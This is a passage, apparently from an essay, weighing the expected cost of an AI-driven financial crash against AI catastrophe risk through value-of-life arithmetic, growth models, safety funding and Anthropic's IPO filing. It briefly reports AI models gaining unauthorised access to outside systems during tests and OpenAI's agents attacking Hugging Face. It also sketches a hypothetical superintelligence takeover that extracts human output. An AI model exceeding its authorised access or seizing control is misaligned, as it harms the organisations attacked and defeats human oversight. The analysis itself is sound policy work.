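The recession in this example is temporary. If a financial crisis instead left consumption 3% lower for the remaining 40 years of an average American's life, each person would lose 1.2 years of consumption. A 30% chance of that is an expected loss of 0.36 years, and the probability of extinction with the same expected loss rises to one in 500. That is still below most experts' estimates, but by much less.

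Both probabilities have to cover the same period. It makes no sense to compare the chance of a recession in the next two years with the chance of extinction this century, because the century will contain many recessions.

### The ranking changes with the size of the catastrophe

Most of the catastrophes that worry legislators are far smaller than extinction. In EPI's example, an AI crash cuts American spending by $200 billion. At $10 million per life, that loss equals 20,000 deaths, about 400 times the 50-death threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law. By the same measure, an event that just met the law's definition by killing 51 people would cause about $510 million of harm.

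This table gives the probability at which a catastrophe would have the same expected cost as a 30% chance of the $200 billion crash. It counts only American deaths.

| Catastrophe | Cost at $10 million per life | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $510 million | None, as even a certain event costs less |
| 20,000 deaths | $200 billion | 30% |
| 1.3 million deaths, about the toll of COVID-19 | $13 trillion | One in 217 |
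| All 340 million Americans | $3,400 trillion | One in 57,000 |

So the ranking depends on which catastrophe someone has in mind. A government that expects AI to cause an occasional disaster with a few hundred victims should probably worry more about a crash, but if it sees even a 1% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, it should worry more about the pandemic.

The value at the bottom of the table differs from the earlier threshold of one in 12,000 because the crash in the table is smaller. Losing 5% of a year's consumption would cost Americans about $950 billion, nearly five times EPI's figure.

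The $200 billion figure probably understates the harm of a crash, partly because it leaves out the suffering of people who lose their jobs. If the true harm were ten times as large, it would equal 200,000 deaths. A crash would then be worse than many more catastrophes, but still far less bad than extinction.

### Is extinction just a very large number of deaths?

Multiplying $10 million by the whole population assumes that everyone dying at once is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) doubts that governments behave as if this were true. She looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

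By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. She guesses that this halved the danger, cutting the chance of an asteroid destroying the country over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,080 lives in expectation, at $0.75 million per life. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million. If we used the lower figure for AI, the extinction risk equivalent to a 5% recession would rise from one in 12,000 to one in 1,200.

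Low spending doesn't show that people place a low value on survival. Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries hope someone else will pay. An American mission that deflects an asteroid also protects France. In a 2023 poll she cites, only 9% of Americans opposed having NASA monitor asteroids and defend against them. Her figures are better evidence that governments would struggle to spend what Jones recommends than that he puts too high a price on a life.

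Extinction could also be worse than the sum of its deaths, because it would end every family, language and institution and prevent all later lives. Jones leaves this out of his main results, but considers a version in which people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. In that version, the draft's baseline spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The units problem affects both numbers, but the increase shows that even a little concern for descendants can raise the spending substantially.

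The loss from a takeover that leaves people alive is harder to measure in consumption. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lists disasters that need not kill anyone, such as a permanent concentration of political power. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a selfish superintelligence might let people keep producing, much as a dictator taxes subjects instead of killing them, because it could take more from them over time. If it took half of everyone's consumption for 40 years, then by the simplest calculation the loss would be 20 years of consumption, a ninth of the loss from extinction. Most people would consider losing all say over their future much worse than a 50% tax, so consumption is a poor measure of that part of the loss.

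### How much risk could AI's benefits justify?

So far the comparison has treated AI only as a source of danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for rapid growth. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times annual consumption in this paper. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so society should start. But as people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the 1% risk is then equivalent to losing 10% of consumption,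 the same as the gain.

How long that takes depends heavily on risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of AI-driven growth | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, its initial cost is 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain. Society should then not start at all, at any of these levels of risk aversion. A small disagreement about the danger can therefore change the recommendation from 40 years of growth to an immediate halt.

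With risk aversion above 1, there is a limit to how much satisfaction wealth can bring. On Jones's numbers for risk aversion of 2, life today scores 6 and infinite wealth would score 7. A one-off gamble on infinite wealth would then be worthwhile only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven, or about 14%. With risk aversion of 1, there is no such limit, and enough wealth could justify almost any gamble.

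Growiec and Prettner find a similar pattern with much faster growth, which they expect could approach 20% to 30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. When they remove the limit on satisfaction, the planner may accept a gamble on AI but still pays a great deal to make it safer. Someone can therefore favour both building advanced AI and spending heavily on safety.

Longer lives could justify more risk than higher incomes could. In Jones's calculations, even people with risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% chance of extinction if success halved their yearly chance of dying, because they care about their total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI. This result relies on treating extinction as many separate deaths. A parent who would accept the gamble for herself might refuse it because her children would die too.

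People may also bear much of the risk from AI before they receive most of the benefit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that an economy can't grow much faster until machines can do nearly all the tasks in a chain of production, because the slowest task holds up the rest. A criminal needs to break only one link in a chain, so a model that is brilliant at software could help someone attack a bank or a virology laboratory years before AI doubles anyone's income.

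### Discounting

For people already alive, discounting makes only a moderate difference over a decade. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life saved in ten years counts 90% as much as one saved today, and at 7% it counts 51% as much.

The discount rate greatly changes how much future generations count. The earlier example had ten trillion future lives spread over 100,000 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, they count for the same as ten billion lives today, not much more than the current world population. At 0.1%, they count for 100 billion.

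It makes sense to discount future money because people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. But it doesn't follow that their lives will matter less. It is also reasonable to discount for the chance that humanity will have died out anyway, since nobody would be alive to benefit. The remaining reason to discount is pure impatience, which many philosophers think doesn't justify valuing a person born in 2200 less than one born today. Someone who agrees with them will find the expected loss from extinction far larger than Jones's estimates.

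### When the worst case decides everything

Another difficulty is that the most extreme outcomes can dominate an average. Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If people are risk-averse and the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its severity increases, the expected loss can be infinite.

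Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that consumption falls to half its current level, a 1 in 20 chance that it falls to a quarter, a 1 in 40 chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on without end. With risk aversion of 2, each halving of consumption doubles the harm. Each outcome is half as likely but twice as bad as the one before, so every step adds the same amount to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. A society that took this calculation literally would give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

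William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special conditions. Extreme outcomes must be likely enough, the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and people must be unable to learn about the danger and act in time. He also argued that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction, which nobody accepts in practice.

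Nordhaus's objection about unlimited harm seems right for AI. Pricing a death at $10 million caps the loss from extinction at 180 years of consumption, so the result is no longer infinite. Weitzman considered a cap like this and noted that the answer then depends heavily on where one sets it. Jones's method has the same weakness, because nobody has observed what people would pay to prevent extinction. Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring if, as Druzin and colleagues argue, AI allows less trial and error than climate change.

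Lashkari raises a milder version of the problem. People may dislike both a risk and not knowing its probability. If experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, a cautious government might plan for 10% instead of an average. This would favour work on catastrophic risk, because estimates of the chance of a recession vary much less. It would also give the expert with the highest estimate a lot of influence over the budget.

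### Whose losses count

Prices based on what people will pay give more weight to rich people, who can pay more. Chevalier cites evidence that the value of a statistical life is about half as large in Europe as in the United States, in line with incomes. In a country with a hundredth of American income, the same approach could price a life at about $100,000. The death of an infant there because an American stock market crash had reduced its family's income would barely affect the total. A single price for every life in the world avoids this, but it would no longer measure what people in poor countries can pay.

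Rich and poor people may also want different things from AI, which a single national average hides. On Jones's figures with risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption to an average American, but to someone who consumes half as much it is worth only 2.5 times their own annual consumption. If AI brings 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption for the average American, who should refuse, but only 5% for the poorer person, who should accept.

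The calculation also gives implausible results at very low incomes. The same version of Jones's model implies that anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year would be better off dead, yet billions of people live on less and plainly value their lives. His figures may be reasonable for middle-income Americans, but we can't use them to estimate what risks the world's poor would accept.

### Several dangers at once

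Even with the right prices, valuing each danger separately can produce a bad budget. As Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck explain in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), paying to prevent one disaster makes people poorer, so paying to prevent the next one is a greater sacrifice.

Suppose society faces ten unrelated catastrophes. People would give up 20% of their consumption to eliminate any one of them, and eliminating it would cost only 10%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by a wide margin. With risk aversion of 2, Martin and Pindyck's method scores a plan to eliminate n of them as:

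(1 + 0.25n) × 0.9ⁿ

The score rises from 1 with no projects to 1.33 with five. A sixth project adds nothing, and every further one makes people worse off. The first five together cut consumption by 41%.

AI safety and financial regulation each cost far less than 10% of consumption, so a government could probably afford good projects of both kinds without reaching this point. The problem becomes serious at Jones's larger figures, because a country that spent 16% of GDP on AI safety would have much less left for preventing pandemics, wars and financial crises.

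The risk of one catastrophe can also make another more worth preventing. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck consider disasters that kill people alongside disasters that only destroy income. They find that people would give up 10% or more of their annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because the economy might also suffer a severe contraction. The risk of pandemics likewise raises what people would pay to avoid economic disasters. A finance ministry that values crash prevention and AI safety each in isolation will probably get both values wrong.

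## Whether a crash would lower or raise catastrophic risk

An AI crash could change the chance of a catastrophe, and even a small change might matter more than the crash itself. By the earlier figures, a crash that cuts American spending by $200 billion does as much harm as adding one in 17,000 to the chance that every American dies. If the crash also moved that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, up or down, that change would matter 17 times as much as the lost spending.

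Nobody has measured how a crash would affect catastrophic risk, and people disagree about whether it would raise or lower it. In the table, "fair" evidence means that something similar has happened before or that there are relevant figures. "Weak" evidence means that the claim rests mostly on argument.

| Effect of a crash | Catastrophic risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows more slowly | Down, after a few years | Fair |
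| Safety researchers get more time | Down, if they keep their funding | Weak |
| Companies cut safety teams | Up | Fair |
| Companies in debt release models too early | Up | Weak |
| Fewer companies compete at the frontier | Either way | Weak |
| The government rescues AI companies | Depends on the terms | Weak |
| China gains ground | Probably up | Weak |
| People who warned of powerful AI lose credibility | Up | Weak |
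| Donors have less to give | Up | Fair for the money, weak for the risk |

### The chips would still be there

A crash would stop companies from buying some new chips, but the old ones would keep running. Suppose AI investment doubled every year until it reached $800 billion in 2026, and all the equipment lasts five years. This table shows how much equipment would be in use at the end of each year, in trillions of dollars at purchase price.

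| Yearly investment after 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1.1 trillion and stays there | 1.55 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Halves to $400 billion | 1.55 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Stops completely | 1.55 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

If investment halves, the stock of equipment keeps growing for three years, though it ends up about half as large as it would have been. Even if investment stops, the stock shrinks by only a tenth in the first two years. If the equipment lasted only three years, stopping investment would cut the stock by more than 40% in those two years, but halving investment would still leave slightly more equipment than there was in 2026.

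Leicht similarly thinks the money for the next few years of construction is mostly committed, and that all the computing power needed for human-level AI may already be on its way.

However, a purchase commitment holds only if both the buyer and the supplier can meet it. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year. The company had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so it could have paid at that rate for nearly three years with no revenue. But a builder that can't borrow can't finish a data centre, even if its future tenant has plenty of money, so a crash would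 remove the computing power that has been contracted for but not yet built.

The rest of the computing capacity might become very cheap. Capacity is so scarce that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on short-term computing deals, which cost it much more than its long-term ones. After a bust, lenders who had taken over half-empty data centres would accept any rent that covered more than the running costs, and the AI companies that still had cash could train larger models for the same money.

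A crash caused by weak demand could speed up research for a while at the best-funded companies, even if they don't rent more computing power. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments whether or not its customers use the capacity. Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers and 40% for research. If customers use a third less, the company can move the idle capacity to research, which then has 50% more computing power at almost no extra cost.

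After the dot-com crash, much of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused and the price of bandwidth fell, which helped the next generation of internet companies. A glut of AI chips would end sooner because chips wear out faster than cable, but until then it would also help people who could not previously afford to train or run a dangerous model.

### How much time would a slowdown buy?

A lasting crash would eventually slow AI progress. Suppose that 40% of progress comes from growth in computing power and 60% from better algorithms, the split in Cotra's example, and that a dangerous system is three years away. If a crash halves the contribution from computing power and does not affect work on algorithms, the system arrives nine months later. If it also slows work on algorithms by a quarter, because researchers have less computing power for experiments, the delay is about nineteen months.

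Nineteen months could be very useful to safety researchers if they still had jobs and their own computing power. But much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI helping with the research, and those models would still exist after a fall in share prices. Mowshowitz describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that had to cut its payroll would have even more reason to hand research over to models.

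### Safety work at companies short of money

Safety researchers would probably lose jobs in a crash, because their teams bring in little revenue and are an obvious place to save. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in early 2023, while it was cutting 10,000 jobs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. But safety teams aren't secure in good times either, so some of those jobs might have been lost without a crash. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI in May 2024, during the boom and less than a year after announcing it.

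Models might take over some of the work. Anthropic already tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the company's admission that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". If a crash led Anthropic to dismiss some of the people who check this work, it would depend even more on models it can't fully assess.

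A company close to bankruptcy also has a reason to take risks at other people's expense. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". Suppose an AI company owes $100 billion and would be worth $80 billion if it tested its next model properly. Its shareholders would get nothing. If it skips the tests, there is a 30% chance that the model succeeds and the company is worth $150 billion, and a 70% chance that something goes wrong and it is worth $20 billion. Skipping the tests lowers the company's average value from $80 billion to $59 billion and is bad for lenders and the public, but shareholders gain because they now have a 30% chance of getting $50 billion.

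This theory is well established for banks, but there is no good test of it for AI developers. It also applies only to companies with heavy debts, and Anthropic's cash makes it an unlikely case for now. Anthropic's owners have also given themselves some protection from ordinary shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz is less reassured, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also considers the trust a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

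A crash would bankrupt some developers, and the survivors might find it easier to agree on precautions. Ten companies form 45 pairs of rivals that have to trust each other, while three companies form only three pairs. This could matter a lot if other developers share Anthropic's position, which, according to Mowshowitz, is to let outside evaluators work inside the company but slow down only if the whole industry does. But a few survivors would also have more power over governments and customers, and a serious flaw in one company's model would affect more people. No comparable industry is a good guide to which effect would be stronger.

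### Defence contracts and China

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British foreign-policy think tank Chatham House, predicts that American AI companies would respond to a bust by shrinking, raising prices and seeking more defence work. Governments are reliable customers in a slump, and the Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

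Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests why it might be dangerous for an AI company to depend on government contracts. Anthropic refused to permit all lawful government uses of its models, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic could afford to lose those customers, but a company that needed a government contract to pay its lenders would find it much harder to refuse.

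Chatham House also expects China to gain. Chinese AI draws on state investment, subsidies and private money, and its developers have concentrated on small, cheap, open models. If American companies retreated to rich customers and the military, Chinese ones could supply most of the developing world, and countries that had built their infrastructure around Chinese AI would find it expensive to switch.

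This prediction is partly based on the assumption that language models had plateaued, which has turned out to be wrong. Debt could still cause a crash, but American companies would enter it with much better models than Chatham House assumed. Its view that China is more insulated is also questionable, since Chinese exporters would suffer in a world recession.

Even if China did gain ground, the effect on catastrophic risk would be indirect. Nobody can withdraw an open model after discovering that it is dangerous, so wider use of open models makes misuse harder to stop. A smaller American lead might also persuade the US government that safety rules would put the country at too much risk of falling behind. But these are guesses about how two governments would react, and a slump in both countries might instead make each less afraid of falling behind.

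### A government rescue

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips, then quickly withdrew the word. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and if one failed, others would take its place. This argument is good when one company fails but much weaker when lenders turn away all of them at once.

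The government could mount a rescue without buying shares, by guaranteeing loans, buying computing power it doesn't need, or letting electricity companies recover their losses from households. Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told Hendrix that many data-centre deals already leave local utilities and taxpayers "holding the bag". If a utility builds power lines for a data centre that then closes, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the lines.

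The government's conflict of interest would be clearest if it owned part of a company it had rescued. If it held 20% of an AI company worth $500 billion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost taxpayers $10 billion, and officials would have to defend the rule to people who had just paid for the rescue.

The rescue of General Motors in 2009 shows how hard it is to tell whether government ownership weakens safety regulation. The government owned about 60% of the company at first and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it eventually linked to 124 deaths. The federal safety regulator had decided against a formal investigation in 2007, before the rescue, and again in 2010, while the government was the largest shareholder. Ownership therefore can't explain the whole failure.

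A rescue could also lower the risk. A company about to run out of money can't refuse much, so the government could demand outside testing, limits on training or a veto over releases in return for its help. As with Ramzanali's financial reforms, someone would have to draft these conditions before the crash. In 2008 officials wrote most of the rescue terms in a few days and were focused on keeping banks open.

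### Leicht's argument about credibility

Leicht expects AI progress to survive a crash, but fears that good AI policy might not. He gives three reasons why investors could lose money even if AI succeeds:

1. They have made bets that can't all pay off. Some money assumes that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, and some assumes that every country will build its own data centres. Similarly, either the companies that develop models will keep most of the profits, or the companies that build products on top of them will.
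2. AI companies depend on political support for permits, energy and favourable copyright rules. If politicians lose interest, investors lose confidence, which gives politicians another reason to lose interest.
3. AI simply looks like a bubble, so nervous investors may sell early whether or not it is one.

Technical progress in AI can cause financial losses. In January 2025, a cheap but capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek led investors to think that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its value in a day.

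A crash would do political damage because experts on advanced AI earned their reputations by telling policymakers that AI would advance faster than most people expected, often citing rising investment as evidence. It would seem to prove them wrong, even if the models were still improving. Leicht thinks policies against catastrophic risk would suffer especially, because they usually depend on people believing the boldest forecasts and neither American party reliably supports them. He also expects populists to use the crash as a reason to ignore serious claims about AI.

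He advises these experts to say little until the moment passes. Explaining that they never ruled out a crash might be accurate, but it would remind everyone of what they used to say. He also thinks a crash might break policymakers' tendency to judge AI by the latest public product, which would be a benefit because some of the worst dangers come from models that companies use only internally.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a small test of Leicht's theory. Many users were disappointed, and Leicht reports that policymakers were soon asking whether the model's failure meant that AI was fading. Within days, Sacks wrote that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. Both reactions fit the theory. But California's governor signed SB 53 less than eight weeks after the release, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The White House tried to override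 state AI laws that autumn and winter, but Congress had considered the same idea before GPT-5 came out.

The disappointment therefore gave opponents of regulation an argument without changing much policy. It also faded quickly, because later models were much better. The episode is only weak evidence against Leicht, since few people lost savings or jobs because of GPT-5. A real crash would last longer, and some warnings now include dates. If share prices collapsed in 2027 and Christiano's three years then passed without a takeover, officials would have more reason to stop listening to such warnings than they had in 2025.

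Crashes also create demand for new rules. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts in 2002, after the dot-com crash and the Enron fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking in 2010. Both laws dealt with harm that voters had just suffered. After an AI crash, legislators would probably be eager to regulate data-centre loans, and AI companies would have less money for lobbying. Legislators would be much less likely to address loss of control over AI, unless safety campaigners had connected it to the crash.

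### Donors whose money is in AI

AI safety groups have already suddenly lost a major donor once. In 2022, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised well over $100 million, much of it for reducing catastrophic risks. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some groups never received grants they had planned around. Fraud as well as a falling market caused the collapse, but the groups were vulnerable to either because their money depended on one volatile asset.

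Anthropic may soon create a much larger version of this dependence. It sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, works out what its charitable commitments were worth at different prices:

| Share price | Value of the commitments |
|---|---|
| $95, early on the first day of trading | $156 billion |
| $87.64, two trading days later | $144 billion |
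| $83, the offer price | About $136 billion |

These commitments consist of shares pledged by employees, shares that Anthropic adds to match those pledges, and a company fund that holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. The fund may receive another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value, so it is designed to grow in a boom. The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic tells investors that these promises are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

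The donors can't protect themselves by selling now, because most employees have to wait until the spring of 2027 and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Shareholders might also come to resent the cost of matching employees' donations, which is the subject of Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Matching cost Anthropic $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss of $567 million.

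Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, mentions causes from global health to animal welfare. But the total is so large that safety groups might still be better off after a crash than they were before the windfall. If the shares fell by 80%, the $144 billion would shrink to $29 billion. If donors gave 5% of that to AI safety over ten years, the field would get about $145 million a year, roughly what philanthropists gave it in the mid-2020s. A crash would most endanger groups that hire or sign leases now because they expect much more.

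### Mission hedging

A donor who worries about AI might want to own AI shares. This strategy, called mission hedging, means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse. A charity that fights pollution, for example, could own oil shares. If oil companies do well, there is more pollution, and the charity has more money to fight it. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out the theory in 2017.

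Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and each grant does three times as much good if AI progress is fast as it does if progress is slow. AI shares rise 50% if progress is fast and fall 50% if it is slow, while bonds keep their value. The table shows how much good the foundation can do, with $1 million spent in the slow case counted as 1.

| What happens | Foundation holds bonds | Foundation holds AI shares |
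|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, shares rise | 300 | 450 |
| Slow progress, shares fall | 100 | 50 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 200 | 250 |
| Fast progress, but shares fall | 300 | 150 |

The shares do more good on average than the bonds, even though their expected return is no higher, because they pay the most when money is most useful.

The last row shows the crash that Leicht describes, in which investors lose money but the technology keeps advancing. The foundation then has half as much to spend when grants matter most. If this outcome has more than a one-in-four chance, and the other two remain equally likely, the foundation should hold bonds. Mission hedging therefore depends on share prices rising and falling with the danger, and much of the case for expecting an AI crash is that they might not.

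The strategy has other problems. Its advantage shrinks if a larger budget does less good per dollar, as it usually does. Profits are useless if a catastrophe comes before anyone can spend them. And a foundation that owns AI shares might hesitate to support a law that would lower their price. Donors who got rich from Anthropic probably have a more urgent need to sell some shares when they can, because their hedge is already far larger than any adviser would recommend.

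### What Anthropic tells investors

An S-1 must describe the risks of an investment. Before Anthropic published its own, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock warning that nobody could guarantee the company's products wouldn't cause civilisation to collapse. The actual S-1, published on 26 October 2026, similarly warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

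The financial warnings describe how a crash could begin. Customers can quickly cut their use of Anthropic's models, but the company must keep paying for much of its computing power. If it misses certain payments, other lenders may be able to demand early repayment, and it could lose access to the computers it needs to earn more money.

Anthropic also connects the two dangers. It competes by building the best models, and it tells investors that they may improve faster than it can develop safety measures for them. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In that case, the victims or the government would bear most of the loss.

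These warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta published before its share sale, but they include no probabilities that an investor could use to compare the risk of extinction with the risk of a missed payment.

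Critics have complained more about the emphasis of Anthropic's S-1 than its length. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public. That seems a fair request, because an S-1 covers harm to others mainly when that harm might also lower the share price.

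### Which effects would come first

Most of the effects that raise risk would begin soon after a crash. Donors lose wealth the day shares fall, and companies can lay off staff within weeks. The main effect that lowers risk, slower growth in computing power, would take years to build up.

The net effect therefore depends on when dangerous AI would otherwise arrive. If it is a year or two away, a crash would mostly add to the risk, because it would weaken precautions while leaving nearly all the computers running. If it is fifteen years away, safety groups would have time to rebuild, and slower investment could delay the danger substantially. But investors might return after a few years, as they did to the internet, and undo much of that delay.

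### Could an AI incident start the crash?

Anthropic also tells investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. This would hurt Anthropic even if its own models had worked as intended.

The nuclear industry is a partial precedent. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but American regulators approved no new reactor for more than thirty years after it. Orders had already been falling for several years because reactors were expensive and demand for electricity had slowed, so the accident damaged an industry that was already in financial trouble. An AI incident would probably harm investors most in similar conditions.

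Investors have so far paid little lasting attention to AI incidents. Anthropic's shares sold above the planned range of $70 to $78, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and less than a month after Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins. The government's order in June to withdraw two Anthropic models didn't cause a crash either. To cause one, an incident would probably have to kill people, interrupt a service that millions rely on, or lead a government to stop development for much longer than the June withdrawal lasted.

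Investors seem more worried about regulation. In November 2026, American voters backed limits on data centres. *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that data-centre shares fell sharply because investors expected more regulation and oversight by Congress. The S&P 500 fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By 1 December, the index had lost all its gains for the year and was in a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

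The votes were not the only cause of the fall. Borrowing costs were high and Nvidia was in turmoil that month. On 23 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index jumped by about 6% when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. If reinstating one executive can move the market that much, a serious AI incident or an unexpected ban certainly could. Whether prices stayed low long enough to stop construction would depend mostly on how much debt the companies had.

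A cyberattack could also cause a financial crisis without first changing anyone's opinion of AI. If an AI agent disabled a large payment system for a week, healthy businesses might be unable to pay their staff or suppliers, and banks might stop lending because they couldn't tell who was still solvent. AI shares would fall along with the rest of the market.

A crash caused by a rogue model would have very different political effects from the crash Leicht describes. It would make people who warned about powerful AI look right, whereas a crash caused by disappointing profits makes them look foolish. They would have less money, because their donors' shares would have fallen, but far more politicians would want to hear from them.

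## Where extra effort does the most good

Someone who thinks a catastrophe carries the larger expected loss could still do more good by working to prevent a recession. The value of an extra dollar or hour depends on how much it reduces the expected loss, not on how large that loss is.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Grantmakers often split the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

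- importance, the good that would come from removing 1% of the problem;
- tractability, the percentage of the problem that disappears when total effort rises by 1%;
- neglectedness, the percentage by which one more dollar raises total effort.

Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar. In this example, the smaller risk is the better use of money.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
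|---|---|---|
| Expected loss each year | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Present spending | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of raising spending by 10% | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Loss avoided, if this removes 1% of the risk | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Loss avoided per extra dollar | $1 | $50 |

The advantage shrinks as spending grows. If spending on the smaller risk reached $5 billion, a further 10% increase would cost $500 million and avoid at most $500 million of losses.

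Neglect can also be a bad sign. Donors may have stayed away because nobody knows how to make progress, or because there are too few qualified people to hire.

### What each risk gets now

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main donors to AI safety. Its figures add up to about $550 million of grants in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The $145 million a year that might remain after a fall in Anthropic's shares would be only about a quarter of the 2025 total.

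On the financial side, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, budgeted $643 million for its risk supervision division in 2026. The Federal Reserve budgeted $466 million for supervision and regulation at its Washington board in 2025, and the European Central Bank charged banks €690 million for supervision that year.

| Work | Year | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
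| AI safety grants | 2025 | $550 million | About 1,100 in the whole field |
| AI safety grants | 2026, expected | $1.8 billion | No comparable count |
| Risk supervision at the US deposit insurer | 2026 | $643 million | 2,368 |
| Supervision at the US central bank's board | 2025 | $466 million | 499 in the main division |
| Supervision at the euro area's central bank | 2025 | €690 million | Not included in the fee figures |

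At $1.16 to the euro, the three supervisors together spend about $1.9 billion, and donors now give nearly as much to AI safety. Both figures leave out a lot of spending. The financial total omits the regional Federal Reserve Banks, which employ most of the Federal Reserve's examiners, as well as several other regulators and the banks' own risk departments. The AI total omits government institutes and AI companies' own spending on safety.

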